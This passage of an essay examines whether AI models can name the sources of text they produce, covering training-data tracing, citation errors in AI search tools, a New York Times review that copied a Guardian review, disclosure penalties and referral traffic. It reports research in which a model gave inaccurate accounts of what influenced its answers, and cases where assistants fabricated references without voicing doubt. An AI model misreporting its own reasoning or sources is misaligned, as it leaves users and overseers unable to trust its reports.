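A warning on the right answer requires a search. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that searches the training data of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. That data amounts to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too much to read through for each answer. The developers therefore sorted it in advance, rather like the index of a book, except that the index has an entry starting at every token. The search then works like this:

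1. For each position in the answer, the software looks up the longest run of words from there that appears anywhere in the training data. It drops runs that are only part of a longer one.
2. It keeps the runs least likely to turn up by chance, which tend to be long and contain uncommon words.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each run, and merges overlapping runs.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the user's question and the whole answer, and highlights the matching words for the user.

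All this takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of typical length, so slowness is no longer a good excuse for leaving copied text unmarked.

A match proves that the words were in the training data. If the run is long and unusual, the model is unlikely to have come up with it independently. But the match doesn't show which document the model learned the words from, or whether any single document made a difference. Proving that a document made a difference would require retraining the model without it and seeing what changed. Statistical methods can estimate the effect without retraining, but they need too much computation for trillions of tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the answer or citations for it.

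In one example from the OLMoTrace paper, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace matched them to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. But the line is famous from the first *Hobbit* film, so an assistant that cited the matching document would have credited a fan for the screenwriters' work. The earliest match is usually a better guess at the source than the most relevant one, but only if the documents carry reliable dates and the original is among them.

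The method also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and on passages longer than about 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. Patchwriting would presumably defeat it in the same way.

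Who can run the search depends on who has the training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined what developers had revealed about 41 language model releases, and gave 27 of them no credit for making their training data replicable. Users of those models can't trace an answer even if they have the software and the time, but the developer can because it has the data. GitHub's code referencing already does something similar for Copilot by searching public code. A company that doesn't want to index its training data could at least have the assistant search the web for a few distinctive sentences from its draft, which would have found the magazine essay.

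### Asking the model

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* explains that current models generally can't say where their words came from because they keep no record linking the passages they write to the source documents. When a user asks for references, the model writes them as it writes everything else, by predicting plausible tokens.

The software running the model calculates the probability of every token, and a long run of nearly certain tokens is one clue that the text is memorised. But tokens are also nearly certain when the model counts to fifty, recites a standard licence or repeats a paragraph the user has just pasted in. Even when the text is memorised, the probabilities don't identify its source.

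Models often fail to identify who wrote a published work, even when given its title. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote each one. They scored each answer by the share of names that were wrong or missing. For papers with no more than two citations, the error was above 98 percent in all three models. For the most cited papers, it fell to 36 percent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

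This is bad for Smith, whose forgotten 1975 article would be near the bottom of that scale. The models also tended to add names to short author lists, giving two or three names for papers with a single author, nearly all of them wrong. However, these models are no longer current, and they had to answer. An assistant that could say "I don't know" might do less damage.

The same researchers found that GPT-4o was better at recognising a paper's authors than at recalling them. When they asked it to pick the correct author list from four, it scored 79 percent even on the least cited papers, after a correction for lucky guesses. It did worse when the wrong lists contained the first author's real collaborators, but still much better than chance. So a model that can't produce Smith's name might recognise it in a list of search results. Gupta and Pruthi's experiments with disguised research papers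 suggested the same.

The newest models are surprisingly good at a related task, identifying who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It also named the writers of all 15 recent stories by very popular authors. On recent public texts, its answers were correct 87 percent of the time when it reported at least 25 percent confidence.

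An assistant could use this by rereading its draft and asking who seems to have written each paragraph. That might catch an ending copied from a famous essayist. But it would miss most copying from obscure writers, because success at identifying an author depended on how much of that author's work the model had probably seen. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, identified none of 91 stories by unknown authors.

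Desai and colleagues used only texts that were private or very recent, so the models must have been recognising a writer's habits and subjects rather than remembering the words. An assistant that writes something new in an essayist's manner might therefore recognise the essayist in its own draft and wrongly report that it had copied. Its guess about the author is a good reason to search for the passage, but isn't enough to show that the text was copied.

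Developers might also train models to remember their sources. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) attached identifiers to training documents and gave small models extra practice in going from a document to its facts and from a fact back to its document. This requires a lot of additional training text, with 1.47 billion tokens for the fact-to-document practice alone. The method teaches a model where a fact appears, which isn't quite the same as where a sentence came from.

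For memorised text, a specific notice such as "this is the opening of *Harry Potter*" is feasible when the passage is famous, or when the company checks answers against an index or the web. A model working alone can't be expected to identify a little-known article as the source, but it can still warn that a particular passage may not be original, which tells the user which passage to check. A standing warning that any answer might contain copied text is always feasible but almost useless.

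### Text the assistant has just retrieved

Retrieved text should be easy by comparison, but in practice assistants have often made a mess of it.

In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight AI search tools. They chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked it to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google returned the original article among the first three results. The AI tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. They rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times.

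The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC looked at more typical questions later that year. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. DW (2025), a German broadcaster, reports that the journalists assessed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, and that the questions included "Can Trump run for a third term?"

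Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the AI assistants' answers, according to the EBU's press release. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31 percent, and 20 percent contained major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Broadcasters have an interest in how assistants use their work, so their journalists may have judged the answers strictly. But journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant credits their newsroom with something it never reported.

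Newer figures are better, though they come from different tasks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses that assistants cited were fabricated. It also describes an earlier benchmark of long research reports, in which the cited page supported the claim in 78 percent of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with search. On a harder set of tasks from 2026, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality.

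A company can easily catch fabricated addresses by having software open each link before the user sees it. A working link to the wrong page is harder to catch, and more misleading, because a user who clicks on it finds a real article. Software can help there too, since an ordinary text comparison will find any sentence in the answer that matches a fetched page word for word, without relying on the model's account of what it did.

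A model's account of its sources isn't worth much on its own. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models can report what influenced their answers. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, never acknowledged a user's suggestion that had changed its answer. When a tool's output had made no difference to the answer, the model still credited it about half the time. Training improved these reports, but a company would need to test the reports before relying on them.

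A page can also be in both the training data and the search results. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that the assistant may then write from memory while appearing to use the page, and the words look the same either way. They compared the internal states of nine small and medium-sized models with and without the document, and could often tell from the differences whether the model had been trained on it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored between 0.71 and 0.95, while the best standard measures of how predictable the text was scored between 0.55 and 0.60. The method can show that a model could have written from memory, but not whether it did so in a particular answer.

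Whether a model copied a paragraph from a page it just read or learned the paragraph in training may not matter much for credit, because the page's author deserves credit either way. It matters more for accuracy. If a newspaper has corrected a story since the model was trained, an assistant that recites the old version while linking to the new one attributes to the newspaper a mistake it has already fixed.

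So an assistant can name the specific source of text it has retrieved, and saying only "this is from an existing essay" is inadequate when it has the essay's address. The error rates justify checking the citation but not omitting it.

### Text from the user

When a user pastes in an essay, the assistant mainly has to keep the user's words separate from its own. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a very simple version of this, in which a model either read a word or made one up and then had to say which it had done. The models always recognised words they had made up but were less reliable with words they had been given, chiefly because they sometimes misread those words. Llama 3.3 70B was right at least 94 percent of the time, while a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, did no better than chance in one version of the test. Keeping track of a long draft that the user and the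 assistant have both revised is much harder than remembering one word, but here too software can compare the texts directly.

Mistakes are more likely when there are several sources. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives an example involving "Cash for Clunkers", an American scheme that paid drivers to trade in old cars. A user sent GPT-5.2 a link to an economics paper about the scheme by Mian and Sufi. The model couldn't open it, so it wrote an analysis from other material. Later the user provided the link to the paper and asked for a summary. GPT-5.2 credited the paper to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, whose own paper on the scheme it had probably used for the earlier analysis.

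An assistant can therefore say which of the user's documents a sentence came from, which is useful to someone who has uploaded ten reports. It often can't say who wrote an unsigned document, because the user may have written it, copied it or received it from a colleague. "The second paragraph is from the notes you pasted" is true in all three cases, and it reminds the user to check who wrote the notes.

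A model might be able to guess the author, as the experiment with peer reviews shows, but sometimes it shouldn't offer the guess. Reviewers are anonymous so that they can criticise a colleague's work freely. A duty to name the source whenever possible would need an exception for people who don't want to be named.

### The wrong name

Naming the wrong source deprives the real author of credit, just as naming no source does. The person named may also get the blame for an argument they never made. The user may repeat the mistake in public, and anyone who looks for the original will look in the wrong place.

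Made-up references can be hard to spot because they often contain real pieces. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a nonexistent marketing paper that GPT-4.1 recommended, with authors, journal, volume and page numbers. Some of the authors, part of the title and the journal were real, but they came from different publications. A marketing student might well have cited the paper because a few of the names would have looked familiar.

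Wrong attributions probably aren't random, either. Models recall famous authors much better than obscure ones, so when a model guesses whose idea it is using, it may well credit Smith's argument to the better-known Jones. Radu and Rocher worry that careless human authors do this. An assistant that did it for millions of users would make the problem worse, and Smith would be harder to find than if the assistant had named nobody.

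A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken attribution. If the assistant says that a paragraph may come from an existing essay and it doesn't, the user wastes a minute on a search or rewrites a paragraph that was fine. An assistant should therefore need less evidence to disclose than to attribute. If it has the essay's text in its context, or a search finds an exact match, it can name the essayist. If the ending only seems familiar, it should say so and offer to search for the source.

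## Whether the notice reaches the later reader and the author

When an assistant recognises a borrowed passage and names the right source, it tells only the user. Whether the author or the later reader benefits depends on what the user does next. A January 2026 New York Times book review is a good test case because a notice might have helped at several points between the AI tool and the reader.

### Two reviews of one novel

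In August 2025, the Guardian published Christobel Kent's review of *Watching Over Her*, a novel by Jean-Baptiste Andrea. On January 6, 2026, the Times published a review of the same book by Alex Preston, a British author and journalist who had written for the paper occasionally since 2021. Late in March, a reader told the Times that the two reviews were alike, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. The website FlowingData reproduces the Guardian's comparison, from which these phrases come:

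| Kent, the Guardian | Preston, the New York Times |
|---|---|
| "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" | "lazy, Machiavellian Stefano" |
| "a song of love to a country of contradictions" | "a love song to a country of contradictions" |
| "battered, war-torn, divided, misguided" | "battered, divided, misguided" |
| "an Italy where life is costume and the performance of art" | "an Italy where life is performance" |
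| "where circuses spring up on wasteland" | "where circuses rise on wasteland" |

Every row except the first comes from a single sentence in which Kent sums up the novel. Preston's version keeps the images in the same order and cuts or swaps a few words, so it is a clear case of patchwriting. The two summaries share at most six consecutive words, or about 40 characters. A filter that looked for exact matches of 50 characters would have missed the copying, but a person who had read both reviews noticed it.

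On March 30, the Times added an editors' note with a link to the Guardian review. Preston had told the paper that he used an AI tool "that incorporated material from the Guardian review into his draft" and that he had failed to find and remove it, according to the wording quoted in IBTimes UK's *The New York Times Drops Freelancer After AI-Generated Book Review Copies Guardian*. The Times called his reliance on AI and his use of another writer's unattributed work a clear violation of its standards, and said he would no longer write for it. Preston apologised to both papers and to Kent. He told TheWrap that he had used an "A.I. editing tool improperly" on his own draft, and that he hadn't used AI for his books or other published pieces.

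Preston and the Times agree that an AI tool brought Kent's phrases into the review. Their statements don't identify the tool, the instructions Preston gave it, or whether it showed him a source. The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* reports that the tool went online and took the passages from the Guardian. This seems to be an inference from how closely the sentences match, but a reasonable one, since Kent's review was only five months old and probably too recent for a model to have memorised. If the tool did fetch the review, it could have named Kent. It may even have listed the Guardian among its sources, somewhere Preston didn't look.

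### What a notice would have changed

Suppose the tool had shown Preston this notice: "The last paragraph contains wording from an existing review." He says he didn't notice that himself. He could have cut the paragraph and written his own ending, and he had good reason to, because people who follow book reviews were the readers most likely to recognise the lines. So a notice that didn't name the source might have prevented the affair. A notice that named Kent would have been better, because Preston could have compared the two reviews and also found the borrowed description of Stefano.

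The notice would have been less useful to the Times. Its editors didn't see Preston's exchange with the tool and would have learned of the notice only if he had forwarded it. The Times counts reliance on AI as a violation in itself, so forwarding the notice would have meant admitting that he had broken its rules.

If Preston had quietly removed the borrowed lines, Kent would have had little to complain about, but readers still wouldn't have known that an AI had worked on the review. Kavanagh (2026), a critic who also writes for the Guardian, thinks they were entitled to know. In *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review*, Kavanagh points out that Preston's apology treats the overlapping language as the mistake, which implies that the review would have been fine without it. Kavanagh thinks people read a review for the critic's own response to a book, and a warning about copied phrases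 does nothing to protect that.

A less scrupulous writer could also use the warning to hide the copying. After learning that a paragraph resembles Kent's, the writer could ask the tool to reword it until nothing matched. The paragraph would still use Kent's judgement of the novel without credit, and the reader who alerted the Times would have had nothing to recognise.

Times readers got a notice almost twelve weeks after the review appeared, but people who had read the review in January wouldn't see the notice unless they went back. Kent got a link, although the notice as quoted by IBTimes UK names the Guardian and not Kent. Both came about because one reader knew the earlier review and wrote in, and an author can't count on that happening.

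### How a notice gets lost

A chat assistant's reply usually contains the text the user wanted with some remarks around it, and the user copies only the text. In the newsletter example, the line "this is from an existing essay" would appear above the three paragraphs, and the subscribers would get the paragraphs without it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Links also often disappear when someone pastes an answer as plain text, and a tool that edits a document directly may put its remarks in a side panel that only the writer sees.

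Later copying makes the problem worse, because an editor who reprints the newsletter on another website can't see the conversation with the AI and has no reason to think there was one. The user may not be able to help either. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* describes a memory experiment that found people soon forget which sentences came from an AI.

Text sometimes loses an accurate label and gains a false one. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list of newsroom mishaps for the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that the New York Times quoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre as saying words that were actually an AI's summary of his views. A label such as "summary" would have prevented the mistake if it had stayed with the text until publication.

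Users may forget to pass on the notice, and they can also gain by leaving it out. If the newsletter writer omits it, she or he gets the credit for a good ending. Passing on the assistant's warning also reveals that the writer used an assistant, and people may think less of the writer for that.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona measured this penalty in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. They compared trust in people and firms that disclosed using AI with trust in those that didn't. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

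- Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20 percent less.

Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. According to OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the experiments, trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

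In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse where the managing director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Some participants saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call close to medium-sized. Participants who saw the disclosure also thought the director was less committed and less authentic, and worked in a less typical way. The sample was small, though a replication found the same pattern. People especially want a human to take some trouble over a dismissal letter, so disclosure might well reduce trust less for a newsletter.

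Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty for disclosure can encourage writers to conceal their AI use, but they also found that trust falls further when somebody else exposes it. Writers therefore do better to disclose only if they expect to be caught. Preston's case is an example of the worst outcome, but the exposure depended on a well-read stranger.

UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports a similar penalty in two experiments with over 4,000 people, who trusted news stories between 7 and 14 percentage points less when they were labelled "AI-generated", whether the stories were true or false. The results of *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 news readers, are less discouraging. Only detailed disclosures reduced trust, but both detailed and short ones made people more likely to check a story's sources. A later reader should do the same with a text of uncertain origin,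 so some loss of trust may be a sign that the notice is working.

Not disclosing AI use can also arouse suspicion. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which people who saw research abstracts without an AI disclosure speculated about who had written them. Disclosure removed these suspicions and increased trust. The same paper cites a survey of 777 researchers in which some gave less calculating reasons for not disclosing. They had decided for themselves that their use was appropriate, or thought that using AI was now normal. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) adds that disclosure in advertising had both positive and negative effects, and that the evidence it reviews comes only from American, Dutch and British samples.

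All of these experiments concern people who admit using AI, which is different from naming a source. Readers who see "As Christobel Kent wrote in the Guardian" learn only that the writer reads other critics, so users who are embarrassed about using AI can still credit Kent without mentioning the assistant, if they know the line is hers.

A user who has been told only that the text comes from "an existing review" does not have that option. At most, the user can say that an AI found the words somewhere, which is awkward to print and does not help Kent.

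### Whether readers follow the links

Authors may hope that an assistant's link will bring them readers even if the user never passes on their names. Much of the evidence comes from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that have appeared at the top of many results pages since 2024. The summaries link to their sources, so they are a fair test of whether a named and linked source keeps its readers.

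In July 2025, the Pew Research Center published an analysis of the browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to share it. That March, 58 percent of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary and in 8 percent of visits to pages with one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same click rates and puts the share of all searches with a summary at about 18 percent. People were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with a summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits to such pages, according to the passage from Pew quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*.

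These figures are good evidence that few people check a summary's sources, but weaker evidence that summaries make people click less. As the researchers acknowledge, Google doesn't add summaries to searches at random. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg is more likely to get a summary than someone looking for their bank's website, and would probably have clicked less even without one. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, after the March searches, so the pages may differ from what people originally saw.

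A randomised experiment avoids the problem of different searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes one in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and increased searches that ended without any click by 33 percent. Users were no more satisfied. This is much better evidence of substitution because the summaries caused the fall in clicks. It still doesn't show that every lost click would have brought a reader, since some people would have opened the page and left at once. It also doesn't show that the summaries copied anyone's wording, which is what courts consider when publishers complain about substitutive summaries.

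The same paper cites a survey by Digital Content Next, an association of publishers. Its members reported that visits from Google fell by a median of 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. Twice as many reported falls as rises. Visits are closer than click rates to what publishers care about, but they can fall for many reasons, and the association isn't neutral.

Google disputes the conclusion. Muscat (2025), in *STUDY*, reported when Pew's figures came out that Google argues AI summaries create new opportunities for people to connect with websites. This could be true of some websites even if clicks fall overall, because a summary might link to a small site that people would have missed on the second page of results.

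*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Washington Post that gives the argument some support. The experiment covered 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website in October and early November 2024. The Post showed 26,639 of them ordinary search results. The other 10,922 also saw an AI answer, placed above the results, which cited up to five articles. The researchers report that AI search diversified readers' collective attention and increased the amount of news they read in common. So the links in an AI answer can influence what people read. But every link led to another Post article, and a reader who stopped at the answer was still on the Post's website, whereas a reader who stops at ChatGPT's answer does not reach the website of the essayist's magazine.

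### Visits from AI assistants

AI assistants outside search engines send websites few visitors. ChatGPT accounts for 0.21 percent of visits to websites and Google for nearly 40 percent, according to figures from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, cited in *Explaining AI referral traffic* (Rijo, 2026). *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits* (locaihost_data, 2026) gives estimates from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb for the 1,000 most popular websites. AI chatbots sent those sites an estimated 0.52 percent of their visits in September 2026, and unpaid search results sent 28 times as many.

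A small share of visits doesn't prove substitution, since people may only be asking assistants fewer questions, but OpenAI's own figures make that explanation less likely. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, reports that ChatGPT gets about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, counting each question that leads it to search the web. Yet by Ahrefs' figures, Google sends websites about 190 times as many visits as ChatGPT does. Together, these figures suggest that a Google search brings websites nearly 40 times as many visits as a ChatGPT question that involves a web search.

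That calculation is very rough because it combines two companies' figures, and because many people use Google just to reach a site they already had in mind, which they wouldn't use ChatGPT for. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes a regular report on AI use that has stopped comparing the two kinds of search because its compilers can no longer do so reliably. But the gap is so wide that assistants would still send far fewer readers per question even if the calculation had a large error.

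Visits from assistants are growing, which is the best evidence for the AI companies' reply. *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge* (Pachal, 2026) reports that visits from ChatGPT to other websites rose 157 percent overnight on May 7, 2026, after OpenAI changed how it handles links, and stayed at the new level. So a company can send more readers to its sources if it wants to, and the low numbers aren't fixed by how people use assistants. But brands' homepages gained the most from this change, and a link to a shoe company's homepage doesn't help the journalist whose review of running shoes informed the answer.

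A company can also stop sending readers to the publishers it used to cite. In November, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by as much as 90 percent without any announcement, even though the publishers' Google rankings were stable. These publishers can't easily tell whether ChatGPT has stopped using their articles or only stopped naming them.

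### Credit in the sentence itself

A notice is more likely to survive if it is part of the text the user wants. If the assistant gives the newsletter writer a sentence that names the essayist and puts the borrowed words in quotation marks, anyone who copies the sentence copies the credit too. The user can still delete the name, but would have to do so deliberately, whereas a notice that appears only in the chat is lost if the user forgets to add the credit to the newsletter.

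Naming the source in the draft itself would have protected Preston better than a warning beside it. If the tool had written that the novel's Italy is a place, in Christobel Kent's words in the Guardian, "where circuses spring up on wasteland", Preston would have found a rival critic quoted in the last lines of his own review. If he had missed it, an editor at the Times would surely have asked about it.

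Quotation marks around a summary in new words would be false, as in the Poilievre case, so the assistant should use them only for words that software has compared with the source. A wrong name would get into print as easily as a right one, so if the assistant only suspects copying, it could leave out the name and put "source to check" in brackets after the sentence. The note is ugly enough that few people would publish it by accident.

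Credit in the text isn't permanent, because a second AI tool asked to make the newsletter more concise might well cut the essayist's name. Google's experience suggests that credit also has little effect on whether readers visit the original. An essayist whose name appears in a thousand newsletters may become better known without earning any income from it.

### Payment without a notice

Licensing gives a publisher income that doesn't depend on what users do with an AI's answers, because the AI company pays for the right to use the publisher's articles. The payment can compensate the publisher when a link doesn't bring visits or a user removes the credit. It can also cover answers that draw slightly on thousands of articles, too many to credit by name.

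But paying for text doesn't tell anyone where it came from. Suppose the maker of Preston's tool had paid the Guardian for a licence. Kent might have received a share of the money, depending on the contract. Preston still wouldn't have known whose phrases were in his draft, and readers of the Times would still have taken Kent's view of the novel for Preston's. The Times would have objected just as strongly, because its complaint was about the lack of attribution, not the lack of payment.

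Small publishers may not get much money either if, as Schrepel suspects, they have little bargaining power. How a company calculates the payment also matters. Under Perplexity's original revenue-sharing programme, publishers earned money when answers cited their work, so a sudden fall in citations like the one Crowe describes would reduce a publisher's income as well as its credit. A flat fee is safer for the publisher but gives the AI company no financial reason to name anyone.

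A publisher that wants both could make credit a condition of the licence, as Creative Commons licences do. The contract could require the assistant to name the author within any passage that uses the author's work, instead of in a list of links below the answer. The newsletter writer would then copy the name along with the passage unless they deliberately removed it.
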